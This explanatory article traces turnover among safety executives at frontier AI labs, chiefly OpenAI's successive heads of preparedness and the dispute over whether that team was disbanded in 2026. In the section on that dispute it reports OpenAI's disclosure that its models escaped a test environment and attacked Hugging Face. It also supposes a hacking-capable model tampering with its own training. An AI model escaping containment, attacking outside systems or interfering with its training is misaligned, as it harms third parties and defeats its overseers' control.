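# Tenure, turnover and reassignment of safety executives at frontier AI labs

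## The safety posts at AI labs and how a term in one can end

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. A safety executive, whatever their job title, is a senior person at such a lab who heads a team or function responsible for studying and limiting the harm the lab's own models could do.

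Many safety executives, especially at OpenAI, have left their posts within a year or two. They may have left because the posts carry little authority and the company doesn't have to heed their warnings, as observers often infer. People also leave jobs because a rival makes a better offer, the company reorganises, or they would rather write code than manage. Judging between these explanations requires knowing which post a person held, what they could decide, and how their term ended.

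### What the safety heads do

Preparedness is the work of measuring whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. The name comes from OpenAI, which set up a Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When it announced the team, OpenAI asked how dangerous its most advanced systems would be if misused, and what a thief could do with stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards against them, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A typical test measures whether a model gives someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon.

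Alignment is the work of making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight", as OpenAI described it in August 2026. An alignment team worries that the model itself might deceive its operators or take actions nobody asked for, while a preparedness team's concerns include, to a large extent, malicious users. Much alignment work is research into training methods.

OpenAI's safety systems department builds safeguards for the models the company releases. Its staff train models to refuse dangerous requests, run monitors that catch misuse, and test whether these measures work. Policy oversight means maintaining a company's safety rules and checking that the company follows them. OpenAI gives this job to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that reviews the evidence on risk. At Anthropic, one person is responsible for it, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees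 the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The safety groups' work overlaps more than this description suggests. Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member who chairs its safety committee, described the company's groups during the 2026 court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a copy of an item from The Verge, he listed safety systems, preparedness, alignment, a model policy team that writes the specification of how models should behave, and several teams for investigations. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, a job advertisement, gives the preparedness team the task of predicting "misalignment propensities", which sounds like alignment work.

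One post may also sit inside another. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) placed the job within the Safety Systems organisation, which had its own head. OpenAI's job advert, *Head of Preparedness*, describes the role as the "directly responsible leader" for tests, threat models and mitigations, in charge of a small team. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on the company's legal duties, lists the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness side by side among the officers who may propose changes to it. Anyone counting OpenAI's safety executives therefore has to decide whether to treat these as one post or two.

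Titles change, and one person may hold more than one. Mia Glaese was both vice president of research and head of alignment at OpenAI until July 2026, when she became vice president of research and safety. OpenAI eliminated the title of head of trust and safety in 2023. Dave Willner, who held it, stepped down that July, and the company stopped looking for a successor. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI replaced his division with three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

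A safety post and its team do not always last equally long. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team from its first head, Madry, in July 2024, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. By April 2025 Candela had also left the role, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Eight months later, OpenAI was advertising a job with the same title. A long vacancy may be as much a sign of a company's priorities as a short term is.

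An executive may hold a safety post for much less time than they work at the company. Madry joined OpenAI in 2023, lost or left the preparedness post in mid-2024, and stayed for nearly two more years in other work. He resigned in May 2026 and announced his return that October, to work on safety questions alongside the chief scientist, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

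### Deciding and advising

Suppose a lab plans to release a newly trained model in two weeks. The preparedness team tests it and finds that it gives a novice real help in making a known pathogen. The head of preparedness writes up the finding and recommends delaying the release until the company has better safeguards. If the company's rules allow her to stop the launch, she has a decision right, meaning a written power to settle the question. If the rules require her to send the report to the chief executive, who then decides, her role is advisory, whatever her title.

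OpenAI's rules make its safety staff advisers, so a head of preparedness is two steps away from the decision to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes "all final decisions", which the board can reverse. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that the leadership may decide without it. The process was much the same from the start. In December 2023 Madry told Bloomberg, in a report that The Edge Singapore carried, that his team would send the group a monthly report, which the group would analyse before making recommendations to Altman and the board.

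An adviser can still have a good deal of influence. If a chief executive releases a model against a written recommendation, the board, a court or a newspaper may one day read that recommendation, and many chief executives would rather accept a two-week delay. But this influence depends on the adviser's reputation and the chief executive's trust, which a successor does not inherit with the job, so two people who hold the same post under the same rules can differ greatly in what they are able to stop.

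### How a term ends

Reassignment is a move to another job in the same company, whoever asked for it. Outsiders can seldom tell who did. Obsolete wrote that OpenAI "removed" Madry from the preparedness post, whereas Candela said he moved to a team working on health care because he wanted to get back to building things. A company can reassign someone to get rid of an obstacle or to put a valued researcher where it most wants results. The second reason suggests that the company ranked the safety post lower, but it doesn't show how much authority the holder had.

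A resignation ends the person's employment along with the term. If the person complains publicly on leaving, outsiders get a first-hand account of what the post could not do. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" when he left in May 2024. Such an account gives only one side of a dispute, though it usually comes from the person who knows the post best. A resignation without public comment is much harder to interpret, because the person may have left over the same grievance, for a better offer, or for reasons unrelated to work.

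Dismissal, where the company ends the employment against the person's will, matters more for independence than any other ending. A safety head whom the chief executive can fire for an unwelcome report is in a weaker position than one who can be removed only with the board's consent. Both sides usually have reasons to call a dismissal something else, so dismissals may be more common than the record shows.

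In a dissolution, the company abolishes the team, and the head's job generally goes with it. If the company does this while the head is still in place and objects, it shows that the head could not protect even the team. If the head has already left, the breakup may show only that the team depended on one person. The work may continue elsewhere, as Kolter said of some of the research of two teams that OpenAI had dissolved.

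A merger keeps the safety function but puts it under the head of another function. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left that month. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If safety work gets that role, the merger gives safety staff more authority. The concern is that a safety head must now first persuade an executive who is also responsible for research progress, and that objections may not get past that executive.

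An interim head runs a function while the company looks for a permanent one. The term is meant to be short, so its length isn't evidence of why safety executives leave, and counting it with other terms would exaggerate turnover. The function may still be weaker during that time, because an interim head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to block a launch. The end of an interim term is easy to miss. OpenAI named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems in July 2026. In August a spokesperson called her simply "our head of safety" in a statement printed in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). It is unclear from that wording whether she had become the permanent head.

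### The limits of the public record

Companies tend to publicize a safety executive's arrival more than their departure from the post. When OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness in February 2026, Altman announced it in a post on X, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI made no public announcement when it moved Madry in 2024. Candela's move became public through his LinkedIn profile three weeks after it happened. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in 2026 after less than a year, also without an announcement, and Fortune (2026) reported the departure, citing the Financial Times. Even Madry's return, which OpenAI had reason to publicize, became public through his own post on X. OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, carried nothing about it between early October and early November 2026.

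The dates are therefore approximate. Candela's term lasted about eight months, so an error of three weeks would be nearly a tenth of it.

The reports of Heidecke's departure in PYMNTS, TNW and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* all come from a single Wired story about a memo to staff. Engadget took the year he joined OpenAI from LinkedIn.

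In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the newspaper did not withdraw the story. In both accounts, senior staff were in charge of separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk, so the dispute was partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

This secrecy extends to other executive posts. When OpenAI moved its chief operating officer to special projects in April 2026, the news came from a memo that reporters had seen, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). An unannounced exit is therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding something about safety in particular. Uneven press coverage probably also biases comparisons between companies. Reporters follow OpenAI closely, but a quiet change at a lab they cover less may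 never become known, so a lab that appears stable may only be less well observed.

### What a short term could mean

Doubts about the authority of these posts date back to the start of OpenAI's Preparedness team. When an OpenAI employee writing as leopold announced the team on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, a reader asked whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that the company should stop its research. The reader thought the team might be mere "safety-washing" if management would not listen, and later complained of getting no answer.

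The written rules make the head of preparedness an adviser. Turnover might show whether the advice affects decisions. If the leadership regularly sets it aside, able people will tire of giving it and leave after short terms. The leadership may also reassign a head who objects too often, with the same result.

Short terms can have other causes. A young company that reorganises every few months will shorten everyone's time in post, and labs also hire staff away from one another. Some rotation is deliberate. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, though the leadership may reappoint them. A safety head with the power to delay launches will also make enemies, and so could have a shorter term than one whom everybody can safely ignore.

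If safety executives leave because they have too little authority, they should leave sooner than other executives at the same company, and those who speak about it afterwards should complain that they were overruled or given too few resources. If they leave because of general upheaval at the company, the heads of sales and product should leave just as quickly.

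## OpenAI's first heads of preparedness, from Madry's reassignment to the 2025 vacancy

Three people led OpenAI's Preparedness team between its creation in October 2023 and March 2025. For the rest of 2025 the company named nobody.

| Head of preparedness | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | 26 October 2023 | mid-July 2024 | just under 9 months |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng | mid-July 2024 | November 2024 | about 4 months |
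| Candela alone | November 2024 | late March 2025 | about 4 months |
| Nobody named | late March 2025 | still open at the end of December 2025 | more than 9 months |

### Madry sets up the team

Sources disagree about when the team began. OpenAI's blog feed dates the announcement to 26 October 2023, and Das (2023) reported it the next day in *AI's DEFCON Team*. Obsolete dates the team to December 2023, but that is probably the date of the Preparedness Framework. In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a Senate forum on 6 December, Madry said that OpenAI had already launched the team and was still developing the framework. Counting from December would make his term about seven months instead of nearly nine.

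In October the team was still being formed. OpenAI wrote in its submission to the UK AI Safety Summit that it was "creating" a team. The company was advertising for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer, according to DIGIT, which also noted that Madry had worked full-time at OpenAI for only about six months. In a talk on 9 December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), Madry still called it "a new team I'm building". In the recruiting post, leopold mentioned two early members, Tejal and Kevin. Tejal was presumably Tejal Patwardhan, who later ran much of the team's work.

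Madry's main task was to write the rules the team would work by, which OpenAI first called a Risk-Informed Development Policy and later the Preparedness Framework. He told the Senate forum that the team would test models for four kinds of risk: personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models acting autonomously. The team would also look for dangers nobody had thought of yet.

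OpenAI held a public contest to find some of those unforeseen dangers and gave each of ten winners $25,000 in credits for using its models. Hundreds of people entered, and about 70 per cent of them stressed the use of models for persuasion. The winning entries included ways to start a financial crisis in an important country and to tamper with a patient's medication.

Madry spent most of his term hiring people and designing procedures. When OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024, its Preparedness Framework was about seven months old, which was hardly enough time to learn how the company's leadership would treat an unwelcome recommendation.

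### Madry's move to research

The Information first reported the move, writing in its headline that OpenAI "removes" its safety leader. According to the report, the company had told staff the week before that Madry would take a "bigger role within the research organization". He would work on reasoning, or getting models to work through a problem in steps before they answer. A person who had seen the announcement said the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

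Other reports soon followed. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* cited sources who confirmed that OpenAI had removed Madry from his role and given him a job focused on reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do "core AI safety work". On Tuesday 23 July, Altman wrote on X that Madry was working on a new and very important research project. Madry did not respond to Kaur and Biswas of Reuters, but a company spokesperson repeated the promise of a bigger role in research.

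In all of these accounts, Madry moved from the safety post to research work. They differ on whether this was a promotion, and none establishes who proposed the move. "Removed" implies that the company did, but CNBC doesn't present the word as a quotation, so it may be the reporters' own description of what their sources confirmed.

The project was plausibly as important as Altman said. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and the company has built much of its later work on the same approach. A researcher could reasonably have preferred that job. Still, someone could take on a bigger research role and lose influence over safety, and OpenAI did not explain what the "core AI safety work" would be.

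A former senior employee told Obsolete in 2025 that Madry's reassignment had been particularly alarming because, for a time, nobody else at the company whose job was safety had been "empowered at all". The remark suggests that Madry had real influence, which counts against the view that the post was always for show. His influence was probably personal, since the framework only let him make recommendations and The Information's headline called him a onetime ally of Altman. The evidence is limited, however, because the employee was anonymous and Obsolete reported no launch that Madry had delayed or changed.

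On Monday 22 July, less than a week after the move and a day before Altman's post, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's handling of "emerging safety concerns". They asked what the company was doing to meet its public commitments on safety, how it evaluated its progress, and how it identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats. They wanted answers by 13 August.

CNBC reported the letter and the reassignment together, but nothing in its report connects them except the timing. OpenAI told its staff about the move before the senators sent the letter, so the letter could have prompted the move only if the company knew it was coming. The passages of the letter that CNBC quoted don't mention Madry. Before either event, the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team had left in May, and current and former employees had published an open letter in June about weak oversight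 of AI companies, so the senators had enough reason to write without any news of Madry. The timing was still bad for OpenAI, which had three weeks to explain its safety evaluations just after the person in charge of many of them had changed jobs.

### Madry's resignation and return

Madry resigned from OpenAI in May 2026 without publicly complaining about safety. He called his time there "the experience of a lifetime", according to Infobae, and said he wanted to work on how AI could change the way companies understand information and make decisions.

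In a post on 19 October 2026, reproduced in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), Madry wrote that his departure had turned out to be "more of a sabbatical". He said that in May he had thought making AI more useful to people mattered most, but that AI progress had since entered a "different regime" in which safety had to be a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he had asked Madry to come back and work with him on the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for the company's strategy. The next day Altman thanked Madry for accepting "our request".

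This makes it less likely that OpenAI moved Madry in 2024 to get rid of a troublesome safety head, since companies don't often ask such people back, especially to work on safety. But in September 2026 OpenAI had given a model its highest rating for cyber risk for the first time, so it may have needed the kind of person it had found inconvenient in 2024. Still, Madry's explanation suggests that his priorities shifted between safety and other work, which would fit a willing move to reasoning research.

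Infobae noted that neither Madry nor Pachocki gave a formal title for the new job. Any influence Madry has since returning again seems to depend on senior colleagues wanting his advice.

### The joint takeover by Candela and Weng

Altman replaced Madry with Candela and Weng, writing that they were taking over the Preparedness team "as part of unifying our safety work". Weng already ran the safety systems department, and Candela came from it. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a recorded talk for the company's online community, Candela said he had first joined a "tiny team" in that department that studied how people interact with AI. He said he was then asked to help with preparedness, a job that "was not on my bingo card".

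There is a practical case for combining the two functions. A test that finds a model can help with a cyberattack is of little use unless somebody builds a safeguard, and the people who build safeguards need to know which dangers to guard against. The drawback is that the same leaders then build the protections and judge whether they are good enough. When Madry ran preparedness separately, he could in principle tell the safety systems department that its work was inadequate, but under the new arrangement the head of that department co-led the preparedness team.

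Robson (2024), in *OpenAI safety leader switches duties to work on "very important research project"*, wrote that Madry was leaving the role temporarily, and Reuters reported that the two executives would take over "in the meanwhile". But the sentences both outlets quoted from Altman's post set no time limit, and Madry did not return to the role.

Patwardhan did much of the managing. Kaur and Biswas noted that The Information had reported she would run most of the team's work, and Obsolete added that she had graduated from Harvard in 2020. It is unclear how Candela, Weng and Patwardhan divided decisions. Two senior heads and a deputy in daily charge can work well together, but the organisation chart did not show which of the three would argue with Altman about a launch.

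Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, about four months after she and Candela took over preparedness, and Candela became the only head. Weng later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

The board's Safety and Security Committee lost members over the same period. OpenAI had set it up in May 2024 to advise the full board on major safety decisions, and its original members included five senior staff: Madry, Weng, Pachocki, the security head Matt Knight, and John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work. By April 2025, according to Obsolete, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI. In less than a year, the executives who knew most about preparedness had left both the preparedness team and the original committee. Schulman had gone to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to Murati's company.

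### Candela becomes an intern

Candela became head of preparedness when Madry left the post in July 2024. Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a third-party copy of his CV, lists him in the role from March 2024 to April 2025. But March must be when he joined OpenAI, because his job at LinkedIn ended that month and he worked on human-AI interaction before he was asked to help with preparedness.

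In mid-April 2025, he announced on LinkedIn that he no longer led the preparedness team. "I'm an intern!" he wrote, explaining that three weeks earlier he had joined a team working on uses of AI in health care. He had become a manager in 2009 and felt more and more cut off from code. The change therefore happened in late March, after he had led the preparedness team, jointly or alone, for about eight months.

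By Candela's own account, his exit was gradual, though Obsolete described it as abrupt. He said in the OpenAI talk in July 2025 that he had already been "wrapping up my stint on preparedness" at the end of 2024. Altman then asked whether he wanted a bigger leadership role, and Candela replied that he would like to be an intern. Candela had also chaired the Safety Advisory Group, according to his CV, but in April an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had been leading the group for two months. Candela therefore seems to have handed over the committee by about the middle of February, well before he left the team.

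He also left when a large piece of work was finished or nearly finished. According to his CV, he drove the second version of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing it. OpenAI published that version the day after his LinkedIn message, shortly after Obsolete contacted the company for comment.

Candela told this story in July, as OpenAI's head of recruiting, at a company event for prospective employees that drew about 11,200 people, according to the host. He would not be expected to complain about the safety post there. But his account agrees with what he wrote in April, before he had the recruiting job, and no colleague has publicly contradicted it. He probably wanted to leave the post, though he might have wanted to stay if it had had more influence.

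The internship lasted two or three months, and he spent it working on tests of how well models answer health questions. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief people officer persuaded him over dinner to become head of recruiting. He held that job for eight months, by the dates in Stackforce's copy of his CV, which is about as long as he had run preparedness. In February 2026 he went back to technical work without a management title. Before OpenAI he had stayed just over four years as a director of engineering at Facebook and two years at LinkedIn, so OpenAI itself seems to be part of the reason he changed jobs so quickly. In the talk, he said that "every quarter here is like a year" elsewhere. This is only one man's career, but it is what one would expect if senior people at OpenAI changed jobs quickly whatever their field.

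### Nine months without a named head

OpenAI did not announce a successor to Candela. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had restructured its safety organisation and consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", which included judging what safeguards a model needed. The group's chair would rotate every year, which was meant to balance continuity with fresh views. Several teams now shared the rest of the preparedness work, such as testing capabilities and building protections.

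On this account, the post no longer existed, so calling it vacant is a little unfair to OpenAI. The new arrangement also had an advantage, because one person ran the team that produced the test results and another reviewed them. If Candela's CV is accurate, he had previously both run that team and chaired the committee that reviewed its results.

The committee could still only recommend, not decide, and the framework published in April did not name its members. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" even inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". With the work spread over several teams, employees and outsiders would have found it harder to know whom to ask about such things than under a single named head.

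OpenAI had no named head of preparedness from late March 2025. It apparently came to want one again, because by 28 December, just over nine months later, it was advertising the job, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026, after more than ten months without a named head, longer than either Madry or Candela had spent in the post.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025, on the day of Candela's LinkedIn message, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini later that week. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for the user. This was the first product OpenAI treated as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which the Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards before release. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe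 biological harm. In August it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed in November and December.

OpenAI made all these decisions without a head of preparedness, who would have been closely concerned with them. The High classifications are the more telling cases, since they show that the procedure could still produce a burdensome precaution. A board panel chaired by Zico Kolter also had the authority to halt releases throughout, as Fortune (2025) reported in November. If the most consequential classifications could go ahead with nobody in the post, the post can't have been essential to the formal process, though an optimist would conclude that the committee had taken over the work successfully.

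GPT-4.1 gives some reason for concern. OpenAI released it without a system card, the report on safety tests that normally accompanies a new model, and told reporters that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Candela's CV says that his team had produced and overseen every system card. But the vacancy may not explain the missing report, because OpenAI had also been late while he was in post. In February 2025 it released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the safety report, which described the tool as a frontier model. Obsolete also pointed out that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, so the lapse was not limited to a company with a vacant safety post.

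Having someone in the post may also not have prevented cuts to testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson disputed that this was a fair description and said the company's practices were still rigorous. If the newspaper was right, much of the change must have happened under Candela, since he had left only a few weeks before the report appeared.

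## The search for a new head of preparedness and Dylan Scandinaro's term

OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness around 18 December 2025. Altman wrote about the job on X nine days later, and press reports followed. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, quoted Altman's warning that it would be "a stressful job" and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

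Altman said OpenAI had to help people defend computer systems without giving attackers the same help, work out how to release models with biological capabilities, and become confident that systems able to improve themselves were safe to run. He also mentioned users' mental health, according to Rogelberg, at a time when OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT. The job listing doesn't mention mental health and covers only capabilities that could cause severe harm, so newspaper readers may have pictured a broader job than the one advertised.

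Rogelberg named Madry as the previous head of preparedness, although Candela had run the team after him for eight months, about as long as Madry had. Candela was evidently not well known for having held the post.

### The terms of the job

The head of preparedness job offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. The salary attracted a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of how much authority the job carried. In May 2026 the Preparedness team advertised for a researcher on self-improving AI at up to $445,000, NE Herald reported, citing Business Insider. A researcher could earn about four-fifths of the head's base salary, which suggests that OpenAI was mostly paying for scarce technical skill.

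The head would "own" OpenAI's preparedness strategy "end-to-end". That meant building tests of what new models could do, working out how those abilities might lead to severe harm, and overseeing the design of safeguards. The tests had to keep up with "rapid product cycles". The head would also revise the Preparedness Framework as new risks appeared. OpenAI wanted someone who could make "high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty" and get colleagues with different interests to agree on safety decisions.

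Only one line of the job listing deals with releases. The head would guide the interpretation of test results and "ensure they directly inform launch decisions", which describes an advisory role. The listing doesn't identify who makes those decisions, and it doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or any right to take a concern to the board.

The job listing does not include setting risk thresholds, although SiliconANGLE listed it among the duties. Setting them would be a considerable power, because the thresholds determine which models need stronger safeguards. The closest duty in the listing is to "refine and evolve" the framework that contains the thresholds.

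The listing didn't specify who the head of preparedness would report to. Employment was at will, so OpenAI could end it at any time, and the company reserved the right to change the pay based on individual performance, company results or market conditions. These terms are ordinary for an American company and probably apply to most jobs at OpenAI, but they don't protect a safety head from dismissal or a pay cut after an unwelcome report. The listing offered neither a fixed term nor a rule that only the board could remove the head, though a candidate could have negotiated better terms in private.

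### Scandinaro's appointment

OpenAI filled the job in less than seven weeks. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) described Scandinaro as a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025, according to the LinkedIn profile summarised in Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Before that he spent nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic (artificially generated) training data for the Gemini models. He had also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots.

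Unlike the earlier heads Madry, a professor, and Candela, a long-time manager, Scandinaro came from a staff position at a rival and had no record inside the company. At first, his influence would have depended heavily on Altman's support.

Altman publicly backed Scandinaro, calling him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and writing that he would "sleep better tonight". He said they would work together "very closely to make the changes we will need across our entire company". Scandinaro wrote in his own post that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to deal with them.

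The hire also had commercial value. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Bloomberg that Anthropic's attention to guardrails had helped it win business customers. Rogelberg cited a count by AlphaSense, a financial data firm, of 418 companies worth at least $1 billion that had mentioned AI-related reputational harm in regulatory filings in the first 11 months of 2025. A well-publicised recruit from Anthropic could reassure customers worried about their reputations, whether or not he had much power. OpenAI also had a technical need. The Decoder noted that, around the time of the appointment, OpenAI disclosed that a new coding model had received a "high" risk rating in cybersecurity tests.

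### The promised changes

Altman's announcement did not specify which changes the company needed. OpenAI does not appear to have credited Scandinaro publicly with any company-wide change afterwards.

Recruitment is the clearest sign of what his team was doing. OpenAI advertised a job on the Preparedness team, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, based in San Francisco or London. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. NE Herald reported that concern about it had grown after rapid progress in OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. The team was thus preparing for one of the three problems Altman had described in December, though hiring researchers for one team is a much smaller step than changing the whole company.

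The team also depended on others to carry out its plans. In its advertisement for a threat modeler, OpenAI wrote that the team set targets for safeguards and partnered "with other staff to achieve these targets". A head of preparedness could therefore need the head of another team to assign engineers to a target. Altman's promise would have mattered most in such cases, since he could tell the other team to cooperate.

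It is unclear whether Scandinaro asked for the head of preparedness's right to propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework or ever used it.

The largest known change to safety work during Scandinaro's term was the July merger of safety with research, and TNW did not report that he had any part in it. He may have achieved things that outsiders can't see, such as privately talking the chief executive out of a bad idea. Still, Altman had promised changes across the company, and nearly six months later there was no public sign that Scandinaro had made any.

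### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* stressed that this came just days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

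On 18 August OpenAI denied the report in a statement to TNW. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) report the same statement.

| Question | Financial Times report | OpenAI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes |
| Who leads the work? | Senior staff, each with a subject such as biological or cyber risk | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement |
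| Where do the staff work? | In other, existing teams | No answer, except that the leaders report to Saachi Jain |
| Is Scandinaro still head of preparedness? | No | No answer |

The two accounts agree that the work has separate subject leaders, and neither mentions a head of preparedness between those leaders and Jain.

They disagree about what happened to everyone else. If the people who test for biological risk now belong to a biosecurity team with other duties, the Preparedness team exists in name only. If they still work with the cyber specialists as one group and have lost only their leader, the Financial Times was wrong to report that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI's statement didn't give the team's size or name its leaders, either of which could have settled this.

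Engadget accepted the denial, corrected its article and apologised. It added that it "understands" Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness and that this is the only change to the team. Reporters use "understands" for information they trust but don't attribute, and here it probably came from OpenAI. TNW conceded that it should have asked for comment but kept its original article below the update. It argued that OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff "within existing teams" had taken over the subjects. This goes slightly too far, because OpenAI confirmed the subject leaders but not that they sit in other teams.

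A little evidence favours OpenAI. On 10 August its careers site still carried an advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, that describes the Preparedness team in the present tense, though companies are often slow to edit job advertisements after a reorganisation. Little evidence supports the "staff cuts" that Engadget's article still mentions, since TNW reported that nobody seemed to have lost a job. The specialists most likely carried on with much the same work under separate leaders, without a head of their own.

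Losing the head of preparedness could matter even if nothing else changed, because some dangers cross the boundaries between subjects. A model that is good at hacking might, for example, use that skill to interfere with its own training, and the leaders for cyber risk and self-improvement might each see only part of the problem. In December OpenAI had wanted one "directly responsible leader" to combine tests, threat models and safeguards into a "coherent" whole. By August the lowest-ranking person responsible for all of this work was Jain, who also ran the rest of safety systems.

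TNW also set out the case for dividing the work. Colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers can get problems fixed. Both arguments are reasonable, and OpenAI has acted on each twice. It gave preparedness a single head in 2023, spread the work across several teams in April 2025, hired a single head again in February 2026, and had divided the leadership by subject by August. Such frequent reversals suggest that the arrangement has depended more on who was available and what else the company was reorganising than on a settled view of how to run preparedness.

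OpenAI reorganised extensively in the summer of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reports that the Financial Times linked the end of the team to a drive to cut secondary projects and concentrate on the main business. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several commercial executives left in the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who said colleagues saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Scandinaro stayed at the company, so the remark may not apply to him.

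Axios reported that Agarwal, who had taken charge of safety governance around the end of Candela's term, left in July. Heidecke, who also worked on safety, left the same month. Scandinaro gave up the preparedness post within weeks of both departures, if the Financial Times dated the change correctly.

### Scandinaro's new work and the empty post

According to the Financial Times, Scandinaro now works on the implications of self-improving AI. TNW, Infobae and Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* relayed the same report, so they don't independently confirm it. Engadget's correction supports the claim that he left the post but doesn't mention his new work. OpenAI's statement refers to an unnamed leader for self-improvement, who may well be Scandinaro. The report is probably right, because OpenAI objected to another part of it but not to this one. Neither the company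 nor Scandinaro seems to have confirmed it publicly.

If this is right, OpenAI reassigned Scandinaro to one part of his old job. TNW called the new brief narrower and, "on most accounts", harder. He had written about irrecoverable harm and may have chosen the role gladly, especially if he thought AI self-improvement was the most urgent danger. Alternatively, the company may have wanted to remove a layer of management and found him something useful to do. He has made no known public complaint.

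His term lasted just under six months, from the announcement on 3 February to the end of July. TNW put it at around five months, which could be more accurate if he started work some weeks after the announcement. By either count, it was the shortest term of any head of preparedness, and shorter than the vacancy before it.

As of late 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor. Madry returned in October but does not appear to have taken the post. In the three years after OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, the team had a named head of preparedness for about 23 months and none for about 13. Unless OpenAI has amended its Frontier Governance Framework, the head of preparedness is still one of the officers who may propose changes to it, even though nobody seems to hold the post.

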